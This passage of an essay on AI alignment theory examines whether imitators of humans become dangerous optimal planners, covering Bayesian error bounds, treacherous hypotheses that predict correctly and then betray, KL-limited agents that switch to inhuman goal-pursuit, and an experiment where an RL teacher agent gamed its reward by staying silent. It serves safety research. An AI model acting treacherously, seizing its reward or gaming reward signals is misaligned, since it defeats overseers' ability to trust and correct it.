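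This view works well if the predictor describes the agent as one more actor in the world. It works less well for an agent like Kosoy's, which is part of the hypothesis that generates the predictions. That hypothesis could predict everything correctly until someone asks about a particular harm, then give that harm a falsely low probability. Only the prior can guard against this. Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior is neutral and expect it to give little weight to models that can sustain a difficult harmful plan. Kosoy disputes a claim close to this.

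A network may also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. The Explainer helps somewhat, because it has to state its reasons plainly and training penalises inconsistent reasons. Bengio and colleagues concede that an optimiser hidden in the weights might still give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. To rule this out, they again argue that such coordinated errors are rare, so they rely on that argument more than its current support justifies.

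They also consider the objection that AI systems must be active to be competitive. A useful system runs experiments, searches databases and asks questions, and one that only answers questions might lose out to agents. They reply that ordinary software can do these things for the predictor by following explicit rules. A learned component may choose which tool to use, provided that it is scored during training by how much closer the prediction gets to the posterior.

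Suppose the system has to predict how many boxes of gloves the receptionist will order, and it can use a telephone. It could make her order easy to predict by calling her and persuading her to order four. Training that rewarded forecasts for coming true would favour such calls. A score that measures distance from Pₙ would not reward making her more predictable, because Pₙ already represents how uncertain her order is, given the evidence. Cohen and Hutter's defence of attention directors relied on the subagent never seeing its choices affect the outside world, so it would not cover a component with a telephone.

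The predictor can also be used to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues claim that a good Scientist AI could in principle recover everything a language model predicts, including the next word that a given person would write. A dental practice could therefore ask it what an excellent receptionist would say to each caller, and give the caller that answer. Even if every answer were an honest forecast, the practice would again have an imitator at its front desk, and the forecasts would include whatever an excellent receptionist would do on learning that she was about to be replaced. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built from the predictor to later work.

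## Whether optimal planning is simpler than human planning

Cohen and Hutter dispute the second and third steps of their version of Krueger's argument but not the first, which is that "accomplish X" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would". If human planning were just as short to describe, a simplicity prior would not lead an imitator to prefer optimal planning.

The premise is appealing because optimal planning seems to need a much shorter program than human planning. To pick the best action, a program needs a loop over the actions, a way to look up the value of each, and a comparison with the best one so far. A program that plans like a human also has to reproduce human biases. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) discusses an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers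 affected how much they would pay for goods. To describe this bias exactly, a program would have to specify how strong it is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and perhaps who is most susceptible. People have hundreds of other biases.

### Search as compression

Hubinger and colleagues give a related reason to expect training to produce planners. They describe a mesa-optimiser as a highly compressed version of the policy it follows, because training only has to encode how to search for good actions, not the actions themselves. In a long maze, a list of every turn takes many bits, while a general maze-solving program is fairly short. Strong enough pressure for short descriptions could therefore produce a program that solves all mazes, even if training included only one. Compression helps less with tic-tac-toe, where a few rules give perfect play, and hardly at all with random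 noise.

They also offer a toy model of why varied tasks favour search. Training can apply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. There are N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. A learned search that contributes x bits whenever it runs costs f(x) bits to build, so each situation gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 10,000, and building a search that contributes 15 bits to each kind of situation uses 2,000 of it. With 100 kinds of situation, each gets 100 bits without the search and 95 with it. With 1,000 kinds, each gets 10 bits without it and 23 with it. People deal with an enormous variety of situations, so under this model an imitator of people would probably benefit from search.

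But the compression argument compares search with memorised answers, and human planning is also a kind of search. The argument supports Krueger's claim that an imitator will contain a planning process, but it doesn't show that the process will be better than a human's.

Suppose the imitator has to predict someone walking through a maze with 1,000 junctions, each with two exits. A list of her choices takes 1,000 bits. A 300-bit search program finds the shortest way out from any junction, and she follows that route 90% of the time. If the imitator treats her mistakes as random, recording her choices takes another 469 bits, for a total of 769. But suppose many of her mistakes come from a habit of keeping to the right-hand wall. Describing the habit takes 60 bits and saves 200, so the shortest of the three descriptions is the search program combined with her habit, at 629 bits.

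### What the goal has to include

A planner also needs a goal, and a goal that works for a human planner may not work for an optimal one. "Leave as few gaps in the diary as possible" describes what the dental receptionist wants well enough, because it never occurs to her to fill the gaps with invented patients. An optimal planner with that goal would invent them, so to fit the record its goal would need extra clauses ruling out this and other tricks. Describing those clauses takes some of the bits saved by not describing her limits.

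Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows how extreme this can be. They were studying a different problem, how to infer people's preferences from their behavior.

They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, biases and oversights. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume an observer who knows π in every situation, and ask whether a simplicity prior would lead that observer to the right pair.

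It would not, because at least three contrived pairs are always close to the shortest:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner ignores rewards and simply outputs π.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The rewards in the previous pair are negative, and the planner takes the action with the lowest.

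The receptionist is perfectly rational under the pair that rewards her for whatever she does. If she forgets to ring a patient back, forgetting was the only action that pair rewarded.

To prove this, let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x, and let c be a small constant. Applying p to R gives π, so K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every compatible pair. A few lines of code turn π into any of the contrived pairs, so each contrived pair has length at most K(π) + c. Therefore no compatible pair can be more than 2c bits shorter than a contrived one. A similar argument shows that if (p, R) is a good account of someone, there is an account about as short with the opposite reward and a planner that reverses it. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish a receptionist who wants a full diary from one who wants an empty diary and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

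The theorem requires a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it fails in some languages, such as one that encodes the sensible account of a person as the single digit 0. Krueger's premise also depends on the language, because "as a human would" adds little length in a language with a short word for "human". A network that has already learned a lot about people may be closer to such a language than to an ordinary programming language.

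Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account of a person that people would find reasonable is longer than the contrived ones. Their evidence for this is less formal. For example, people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, so any one explanation contains choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. A critic objected online that the reasonable account might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, in which case the contrived pairs would have to contain it and be slightly longer. Armstrong replied that the reasonable account contains extra information, such as that the social security effect is a bias while paying more for better chocolate is not. The critic seems right that extra information need not mean extra length, since a short program can settle many questions. But the pair with the reversed reward is a problem for Armstrong and Mindermann's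 purpose either way.

It is much less of a problem for imitation. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences from attributing them in order to predict what people will do. All compatible pairs predict the same actions, so an imitator using any of them would do the receptionist's job exactly as she does. The danger comes when a second system takes the reward function from the pair and maximises it using better methods than hers.

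### What the theorem implies for Krueger's premise

The first inequality in the proof limits how much an imitator can save by assuming that people are rational. Let p* be an optimal planner. For any reward function R that makes p* behave exactly like the receptionist,

K(p*, R) ≥ K(π) − c

An optimal planner may well be simpler than a human one, but it would need a more complicated goal to produce the same behaviour, because a complete description of the receptionist's behaviour cannot be much shorter than K(π), however it is divided between planner and goal. An optimal planner with a short goal gives a shorter description only because it predicts different behaviour. If that difference appears in the record, the data are evidence against the description, as they were when the receptionist simply cancelled appointments. Krueger's argument therefore has to rest on differences that appear only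 in new situations.

The theorem doesn't cover those, because it assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. With a finite record, it can matter whether the bits describe the planner or the goal. Suppose one imitator models the receptionist as a limited planner with a simple goal, and another models her as an optimal planner whose goal has a clause ruling out each trick she has passed up. Both models fit the record equally well. Then the practice installs new software that accepts bookings without a patient's name. The limited planner carries on much as before, since it never looks hard for ways to fill the diary. The optimal planner has no clause about unnamed bookings, so it fills every gap with them. The two models are about the same length, so simplicity alone gives no reason to expect the safer one.

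### The cost of running an optimal planner

The short program that compares all possible plans is also extremely slow. Suppose the receptionist will get 30 requests today and could give any of ten replies to each. There are 10^30 possible sequences of replies, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 30 trillion years to check them all.

How much this matters depends on how the prior penalises time. The speed prior that Filan and colleagues analyse divides a program's weight by its running time. If a human-like planner takes a million steps and the optimal one takes 10^30, the extra time counts against the optimal planner as much as about 80 extra bits of program length. If its program is 200 bits shorter, it still has an advantage of about 120 bits. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a harsher measure, which adds the running time itself to the program's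 length and so gives the optimal planner negligible weight. They use it to show that a penalty for time doesn't rescue Occam's razor, since the planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy itself.

A neural network of fixed size does a fixed amount of calculation before each output, which is too little to search through 10^30 sequences. It has to approximate, which means learning which plans to ignore, when to stop searching and how to judge a plan it hasn't finished working out. Specifying these shortcuts takes bits too. As Hubinger and colleagues note, the best chess and Go programs in 2019 combined a hand-written tree search with learned heuristics. The search takes a few pages of code, while the learned part consists of millions of numbers.

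So we should compare human planning with the best planning that a network can do with its limited computation. We can't tell from the loop over all actions which is shorter. Exact search is still possible for small problems, such as arranging one day's appointments for three dentists. A system that can save intermediate results can also plan for longer, and Hubinger and colleagues expect this to favour mesa-optimisers. A language model can save intermediate results by writing out its reasoning, so the limit on each output doesn't limit the whole plan.

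Hubinger and colleagues expect penalties on description length to favour mesa-optimisers and penalties on running time to disfavour them. A time penalty favours good heuristics worked out during training over computation at run time. They even conjecture, speculatively, that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimiser.

### Do networks resemble a simplicity prior or a speed prior?

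The question of which penalty applies to real networks came up in 2022, in the discussion of Kosoy's argument that an agent could displace an honest model of the brain. Kosoy had assumed that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn roughly as if they had a "bounded simplicity prior". Such a prior favours short hypotheses but excludes, or gives less weight to, those that need too much computation.

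One commenter thought a speed prior would be a better guide to whether a network could develop an internal learner more sophisticated than the process training it. Gradient descent is easy to describe but uses a vast amount of computation, and a finished network can use far less computation for each answer than training used. The commenter argued that there are many simple ways to turn computation into optimisation, but few ways to get the same result with little computation by making the program more complex. Many very simple hypotheses also take so long to calculate that a transformer couldn't represent them.

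The reply was that typical training selects for something like simplicity, not speed. It does this through regularisation, techniques that discourage a network from relying on large or numerous parameters. Algorithms too big for the network are ruled out, but among those that fit, any preference for faster ones is a side effect of the preference for simpler ones. The size limit would matter a lot if good solutions barely fitted, but in practice they seem to be plentiful.

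These positions are easier to reconcile than the exchange suggests, because the commenter was mostly asking what a network can contain, while the reply was about which of those things training is more likely to produce. For Krueger's argument, the limit on network size rules out exact planning on any large problem, but it doesn't rule out a planner that fits easily within the network, and a moderately superhuman planner might fit.

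Designers could also add a speed penalty on purpose. Cohen said in 2019 that he was fairly optimistic about weeding out mesa-optimisers by favouring functions that are fast or use little memory. Kosoy was less hopeful. She thought a mesa-optimiser would add little to the large amount of computation already needed to emulate a brain, so the penalty would have to be extreme, which might make learning infeasible or harm generalisation.

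### Human heuristics as efficient planning

If computation is costly, some human shortcuts may be good planning. This is the idea behind resource rationality, a theory in cognitive science on which people use their limited mental resources efficiently. One version says that a person uses whichever mental procedure m maximises

E[u | m] − k × computation(m)

where u is how good the result is and k is the price of thinking. The receptionist looks at four slots and then stops, because a fifth would probably improve the diary very little and the caller is waiting.

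If this were right, human planning might be much shorter to describe than a list of biases suggests. Suppose that twenty separate limits take 200 bits to describe, but that all of them follow from a single penalty on thinking that takes 30 bits. The optimal planner's description is then shorter by only 30 bits instead of 200, and at 5 bits per cancelled appointment, six cancellations would erase that advantage. The theory also means that a very small edit, setting k to zero, would produce an unlimited planner. However, k affects almost everything the receptionist does, so it should be possible to estimate k fairly precisely from the record.

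Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the theory could in principle explain many biases as efficient in the environment where people evolved. But they think working this out would be extremely difficult, and they object that the theory treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they certainly aren't. Imitation raises a further problem, because what is efficient for a brain isn't necessarily efficient for a network. The receptionist forgets calls because her memory is poor. A network with the whole day's transcript in its input doesn't have that limitation, so it has to learn her forgetting as an extra fact.

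An even simpler way to describe human error is to treat it as noise. In the standard model, the probability of an action a rises exponentially with its value Q(a):

P(a) ∝ exp(β Q(a))

This model adds only one number, β, to an optimal planner. It fits some data on human behaviour well, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. It could also mislead an imitator in the way Krueger feared. Suppose the receptionist chooses the better of two slots 88% of the time when it is worth one unit more, which gives a β of about 2. The model then predicts odds of over 10^17 to 1 that she would take an action worth 20 units more than the alternative. It therefore accounts for her everyday lapses but implies that she hardly ever passes up a large gain. The imitator would learn otherwise only if her record included large gains that she did pass up,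 such as profitable lies she could have told.

### Dai and Cohen on the cost of human detail

Whether the details of human behavior are hard to imitate also matters to anyone choosing what to build. In 2019 Cohen asked online whether large numbers of fast human imitators could prevent the creation of dangerous AI. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, doubted that they would be built in time. He thought an imitation accurate enough to be safe was a much more specific goal than a human-level agent, so it would probably need more computation, data or research.

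Cohen answered that the two tasks looked about equally hard. An agent has to model the world, which contains people, and an imitator has to model people, who have their own models of the world. Dai replied that an agent can choose how much detail it needs. To achieve its goals, it might need to model how people think strategically, but it could ignore the errors they make because of quirks of physiology or because a picture brings back an old memory. An imitator has to predict those errors too. Dai also noted that agents trained by reward had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators had.

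Cohen conceded the point for tasks that barely involve people, such as chess. He thought the games were a special case, because an agent can use its own policy as a model of the other players. He also argued that an imitator only has to model people in situations they will actually be in, while an agent has to predict how they would react to many plans it will never carry out. He expected the common human biases to emerge fairly naturally from modelling people as taking obvious shortcuts to save time and memory, much as resource rationality suggests. He thought an imitator could safely get rarer quirks wrong. He granted that there was probably some effect of the kind Dai described, but expected it to be small.

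Dai also argued that a safe imitator must model human values accurately, whereas a dangerous agent would need to know little more than that people's values differ from its own. Cohen did not think moderate errors about values would be catastrophic, since an imitator completely indifferent to human life would be a very inaccurate model of a person.

Later progress gives each of them some support. The most general AI systems of the 2020s began by imitating human text, so imitation was not too expensive to compete. But those systems became useful long before they could imitate any person accurately, and Dai's concern was about the accuracy needed for safety.

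Dai's argument helps Krueger less than it may seem to. An imitator without the capacity for all the human detail will leave some of it out, but which details it leaves out depends on how many bits each one takes and how much it improves prediction. That the receptionist avoids booking a certain patient on Mondays because he once upset her may take hundreds of bits to explain and matter twice a year, while her habit of stopping after looking at a few slots takes very few bits and matters on every call. Training under a simplicity prior should drop the grudge long before it drops the limit on how many slots she looks at.

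Most of what makes people complicated is probably more like the grudge. An imitator that drops the grudge doesn't have to replace it with optimal planning. It can assign the odd Monday booking a small probability and leave it unexplained. So the premise that human planning takes more bits could be true mainly because of details that have little to do with how far ahead people plan or how much they will do to get what they want. The limits that Krueger needs the imitator to miss take few bits to describe, and most of them affect behaviour all the time. The exceptions are limits that never affected the recorded behaviour, such as the receptionist's cap on gloves while the supplier was rationing them.

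## What has been proved about Bayesian imitators

Cohen and Hutter argued informally, against Krueger, that human data rule out the optimal planner. Their argument has a mathematical counterpart that is much older than the dispute. If a Bayesian imitator's hypotheses include a correct description of the demonstrator, its expected total error is bounded, however many wrong hypotheses start with a higher probability than the correct one.

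### A limit on total error

A Bayesian imitator predicts by averaging the predictions of its hypotheses, weighted by how probable each one currently is. Call this average ξ, call the true description of the demonstrator μ, and let w(μ) be its prior weight. Because μ is one of the hypotheses in the average, ξ must give any record x at least the probability that μ contributes:

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) × μ(x)

Taking logarithms, the imitator's total log loss on any record is at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits worse than if it had known the truth from the start. Averaging over everything the demonstrator might do gives a theorem due to Ray Solomonoff, which Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, restate and extend. In bits, it is

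Σ E[D(μₜ ‖ ξₜ)] ≤ log₂(1/w(μ)), summed over all occasions t = 1, 2, 3, …

where D is the KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator. With a simplicity prior, the right-hand side is the demonstrator's description length K(μ).

Suppose an accurate description of the dental receptionist takes 10,000 bits. If an imitator predicted that she would act like the optimal planner and invent a penalty when a patient cancels, its predictions would diverge from her behaviour by about 4.6 bits per cancellation. It could make this mistake for at most about 2,200 cancellations on average, even if she worked forever. That limit applies to all wrong hypotheses combined, and a wrong planner hypothesis can keep its influence for longer only by predicting what she actually does.

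At least for an ideal learner, this is strong evidence against the claim that a fully trained imitator plans optimally in everything it does, but much weaker evidence that it would avoid rare disasters. The penalty for putting 1% on something the receptionist would never do is very small. A limit of 10,000 bits on the total penalty would allow the imitator to do this on some 690,000 calls, and it would take the forbidden action on about 6,900 of them.

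The theorem also doesn't give the times at which the errors happen. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that a predictor with such a wide range of hypotheses permits no useful guarantee about any particular moment. They prove instead that, after l observations, the expected remaining error is at most about

K(μ | observations so far) + K(l) bits

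The first term is the length of the part of the description that the record hasn't already supplied. In the paper's example, a predictor sees the same detailed picture repeatedly. The original bound allows over six million bits of error, but seeing the picture once supplies nearly all of that information. This matters for imitating humans because a description of a human may be extremely long, and a large record of human behaviour could supply much of it.

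Both bounds hold on average, so an unlucky record can still mislead the imitator. Lattimore and colleagues consider a fair coin and a rival hypothesis that every toss gives a one. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable and the coin happens to give ten ones in a row, the odds favour the wrong hypothesis by 1,024 to 1. They also prove a version of the bound on total error that holds with high probability. For the receptionist, the total error stays below about 174,000 bits with 99% probability.

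### Asking when plausible hypotheses disagree

In Solomonoff's theorem, the demonstrator chooses all the actions and the imitator predicts them. Once the imitator starts choosing the actions, there may be no further human actions to correct it. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues address this by letting the imitator hand any decision back to the demonstrator.

Their imitator ranks its hypotheses from most to least probable. It treats the hypothesis in place k as plausible if

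weight of k ≥ α × (total weight of hypotheses 1 to k)

where α is a small number that the designers choose. For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking the demonstrator to act.

Suppose the dental practice has its first computer failure, and the imitator has three hypotheses about what the receptionist will do when somebody rings for an appointment. All three have made the same predictions until now, so the record hasn't changed their relative weights.

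| Hypothesis | Weight | Write the request on paper | Ask the caller to ring back | Promise a slot that may be taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Nearly accurate | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Switches to filling the diary at any cost | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would promise a doubtful slot 5% of the time. With α = 0.01, all three hypotheses are plausible, and no action has positive probability under all three. Cohen and colleagues' imitator therefore asks the receptionist, who writes the request on paper. Her answer eliminates the switching hypothesis and leaves the other two with weights of about 0.81 and 0.19. On the next call, the imitator writes on paper with probability 0.6, asks the caller to ring back with probability 0.1, and asks the receptionist with probability 0.3. After about 14 more answers from her, the nearly accurate hypothesis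 drops out of the plausible set, and the imitator stops asking.

The safety of this method depends on the accurate hypothesis staying in the plausible set. Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the hypothesis's prior weight. Here that bound is 98.6%. As long as the hypothesis stays in the set, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the human would be to choose that action.

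Even then, the two sets of probabilities are not quite the same. On the second call, the imitator asks the caller to ring back 10% of the time, and the receptionist, when it consults her, does so in another 3% of cases. The total is 13%, compared with 10% if she had been answering every call. Such differences can build up, so Cohen and colleagues need a separate theorem about events. They assume that the world reacts in the same way whoever chose the action. For an event to which the human would give a very small probability p within t steps, the imitator's probability (counting only cases where the truth stays plausible) is at most roughly

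t² s / (ln 1/p)³, where s = A(24/w + 12)/α³

and A is the number of possible actions. If the human would never cause the event, the bound is zero.

The same constant s limits how much the imitator asks. If θₜ is its probability of asking at step t, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most s. The questions can become steadily rarer without ever ending. For example, a probability that fell as 1/√t could satisfy this bound while producing about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and more after that.

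These results are extremely weak as numerical guarantees. In the computer-failure example, s is about 140 million, although the imitator needs only about 15 answers. Over 1,000 steps, the bound on the probability of a bad event is below 1 only if the event's probability under the human is less than about 10^(−22,500). The theorems are more useful for showing that safe imitation is possible in principle, in a world that never restarts, than for estimating the risk of a real system.

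In a simulation in the paper, the imitator did much better than the bounds guarantee. It had about half a million hypotheses and recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of about 12,000 requests each, it consulted the human an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. But the imitator's hypotheses always included the correct description of the human.

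### Hypotheses that wait

The number of questions could be much larger if many wrong hypotheses each predict correctly until a different moment. Christiano raised this problem in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that announced the imitation result. Suppose there are N equally probable hypotheses, one is right, and each of the others disagrees with the human on a different occasion. The imitator has to ask on almost all N occasions, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought the correct model of a human probably had a weight below 2^(−10^14).

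Cohen accepted the example but didn't think real data would behave like this for long. Most wrong hypotheses fail on ordinary observations, and a paragraph of text might eliminate half of them or more. Only treacherous hypotheses, which can deliberately predict correctly and err later, would remain. The number of questions would then depend on the ratio of their combined weight to the weight of the true hypothesis. Christiano replied that this ratio could still be far too large. If models take a trillion bits to describe, it would not be surprising if the intended one were 100 bits longer than a treacherous one, which could mean around 2^100 questions.

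Cohen expected treacherous models to be longer, because they have to compute both what the human would do and when to betray her. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, since a short program can generate and run a long one. That is true of programs in general, but it doesn't establish that treacherous models of people are shorter. Kosoy sketched a different rule for asking, and in a simplified case the number of questions it requires also depends on the ratio. None of these results limits the ratio itself, so the theorem leaves the dispute about treacherous hypotheses mostly unresolved.

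### Adding a reward

The outlook is worse when a second system, an agent, seeks reward. Developers who train a language model by reward commonly use a KL penalty or limit to keep it close to the base model. This is meant to discourage the agent from reliably doing things the base model hardly ever does, since that would incur a large penalty or use up much of the limit. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues describe all leading language models as agents of this kind.

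The method would give considerable protection if the base model were a perfect copy of a trustworthy human. Any action the human never takes would have probability zero, so the agent could not take it under any finite allowance. But suppose the receptionist never lies to patients, and an imitator of her gives lying a 1% probability. An agent that lies 1% of the time then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from her. An imitator can have this flaw even if its log loss is low.

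Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator ξ that uses a simplicity prior over programs. Let U be the agent's goal, let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let v be any level of expected success below the best possible. Then there is a policy π that does better than v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)) + d bits

The right-hand side is the extra length of a hypothesis that switches from imitating the human to pursuing U once E has happened. That length is made up of the goal, the event, the threshold at which its search accepts a plan as good enough, and a small constant d for the rest of the code. The divergence covers everything the policy does up to the end of the period over which the agent is maximising, not just one action.

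The proof pairs every hypothesis about the human with a version that switches to the optimising policy when E happens. If the switch takes Δ bits to write, these versions together still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E happens. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the optimising policy gives it, so the divergence can't exceed Δ bits.

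Suppose the dental practice rewards an agent for a full diary and limits its divergence from an imitator of the receptionist. A computer failure happens for the first time, and Δ is 30 bits. The imitator alone might start filling the diary by any means in about one in a billion such failures. The agent can do so every time with a total divergence of 30 bits. Most of this divergence comes at the start, because once the conversation contains a few ruthless actions, the imitator assigns a higher probability to further ones. Averaged over 10,000 messages, the divergence is only 0.003 bits per message.

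More human data help very little, because the size of the dataset doesn't appear in the bound. As the dataset grows, the simplest events have already happened, and the remaining ones take more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching a round number of steps is an unprecedented event, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

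Krueger's claim about simplicity therefore matters more here than it did for imitation alone. A pure imitator is an optimal planner only if the planner is its leading hypothesis, and ordinary behaviour is strong evidence against that hypothesis. For a reward-seeking agent, a weight of one in a billion on the planner can be enough. Each bit saved in describing a goal also saves one bit in what the agent needs to adopt the corresponding plan. Cohen and Hutter's reassurance about imitators does not apply to these agents.

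The theorem guarantees that such a policy exists within the allowance, but not that training will find it. Not every highly rewarded policy is dangerous, either. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent clever enough to find ways to seize control of its reward, in a setting where only such unsafe strategies can keep the reward close to its maximum.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to write the teacher's side of a conversation. The agent started from Mistral's base model Mixtral-8x7B, which also wrote the student's side. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and those scores were the agent's reward. In each 256-token conversation, the agent had a total KL allowance of 10 or 20 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

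With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to leave the teacher's turns empty. The student usually gave an empty reply in turn, which received a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into each conversation. It used most of its allowance on the first few turns, after which staying silent used up very little more. With 10 nats, it tried the same strategy with moderate success.

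GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. It also rated the original as more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent in 96% of comparisons. Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total allowance the same, which halved the allowance per token. Even so, empty turns stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat agent and became more frequent for the 20-nat agent.

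An allowance of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student's friendly remarks with silence, and infer that the agent is further from people than from the base model. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure it. Internet text contains formatting errors, so blank turns may be more common there than in real lessons.

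The experiment is decent evidence that an agent can use a small allowance to push a predictor into simple behaviour and keep it there. It provides little evidence about planning. Silence is simple, but not because it maximises the reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether nearly optimal behaviour is simple in the way the theorem requires. They did only seven training runs and discarded one, in which the agent hadn't learned to get much reward.

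Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator that asks for help. As long as the true model of the human remains plausible, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would, so an agent close to it is at least as close to the human. In the computer-failure example, the imitator assigns zero probability to promising a doubtful slot, so no divergence allowance is large enough to permit it. The agent must be able to stop and ask for help, because the imitator will sometimes assign zero probability to every action. Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible.

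### When the assumptions fail

All the reassuring theorems need the correct description to be among the hypotheses (realisability). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats this as the only restriction on the choice of hypotheses, but for human demonstrators it is a severe one. If the best available hypothesis has description length L and diverges from the receptionist by an average of ε bits per call, the argument from the weighted average still works, but the limit after n calls becomes

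L + nε bits

With ε = 0.01, a million calls add 10,000 bits, and the total keeps rising. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) describes the error from lacking the right policy as irreducible, because neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it.

The errors can also grow with the length of the imitator's output. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study models that minimise log loss one token at a time. If the true process is among the candidates, the bound on the error doesn't grow with the length of the text. If it isn't, the trained model's squared error can exceed the best candidate's by a factor proportional to that length. They prove that any training objective that adds up losses token by token has this weakness. Other methods avoid it in principle but require impractical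 amounts of computation.

None of this means that errors would favour optimal planning in particular. Data would favour a planner if it were the least inaccurate hypothesis that the learner could represent, but the receptionist's everyday behaviour would still count against it. More seriously, the rule for asking can fail. If every plausible hypothesis leaves out the same human limit, they all agree, and the imitator acts without consulting anyone. Cohen and colleagues hope that the imitator will still avoid bad events if the best approximation to the human makes them unlikely, but they have not proved it.

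*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian inference. It assumes that an action the human took in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Even then, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or become almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If we again assume realisability, meaning that the human's policy belongs to a known class, and that class is learnable in a standard sense, the rate of asking and the added risk of catastrophe both fall to zero over time.

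Real networks also don't average over all hypotheses. Christiano compared training a network to searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and such a learner has much weaker guarantees. If the truth has prior weight w, the learner's error bound typically grows in proportion to 1/w, whereas the bound for full Bayesian prediction grows with the logarithm of 1/w. For a prior weight of 2^(−30), 1/w is about a billion and its base-2 logarithm is 30.

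Evan Hubinger, who led the work on mesa-optimisers, at first objected that the imitation theorem assumed the problem away by making the trained model a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew this objection when Shah pointed out that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, but he still thought that most of the danger came from how gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. Kosoy replied that treacherous hypotheses are a problem even for perfect Bayesians, so solving that case is worthwhile. Both points seem right, so the theorems are more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for certifying any existing network.

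The negative result about reward only requires the imitator to assign some probability to simple, inhuman behaviour, so it doesn't need realisability in the usual sense. We don't know whether a network assigns as much probability to such behaviour as an ideal Bayesian would, and sampling from the base model is a poor way to find out. If the model would start a ruthless plan once in a billion unfamiliar situations, a million test conversations in such situations would probably contain no example. Developers who limit divergence should therefore look at the total over a whole task, as Cohen and colleagues advise, since a limit that looks tiny for each token may add up to enough for the model to switch to inhuman behaviour.

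## Whether training could pass through a dangerous planner

The theorems about Bayesian imitators bound the total error over a whole record, but they mostly don't restrict when the errors happen. An imitator could therefore plan without human limits for part of its training and learn those limits later.

Krueger suggested in 2019 that training could pass through a dangerous planner, in a comment on Cohen's post *Just Imitate Humans?*, after Cohen had argued that human data would eliminate the optimal planner. Krueger was thinking of a learner more like a deep neural network than a Bayesian predictor. On one picture of how networks learn, they have a series of "aha" moments, in which they find a very general explanation of the data, mixed with something like memorising the cases that don't fit. A network might learn to plan in one of these moments and learn the bounds, heuristics and restrictions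 of human planning only later, and it would be dangerous in between.

### The window between planning and human planning

An ideal Bayesian imitator could have such a window too. In the earlier example, the dental receptionist has to cancel forty appointments without inventing a penalty before the optimal-planner hypothesis is no longer the most probable. At two a day, that takes about a month of work, so an imitator that took over the phones in the second week would probably invent penalties. Cohen expected the data to rule out the planner hypothesis immediately. That is reasonable if developers train the imitator on years of records before using it, but not if they use it from the start.

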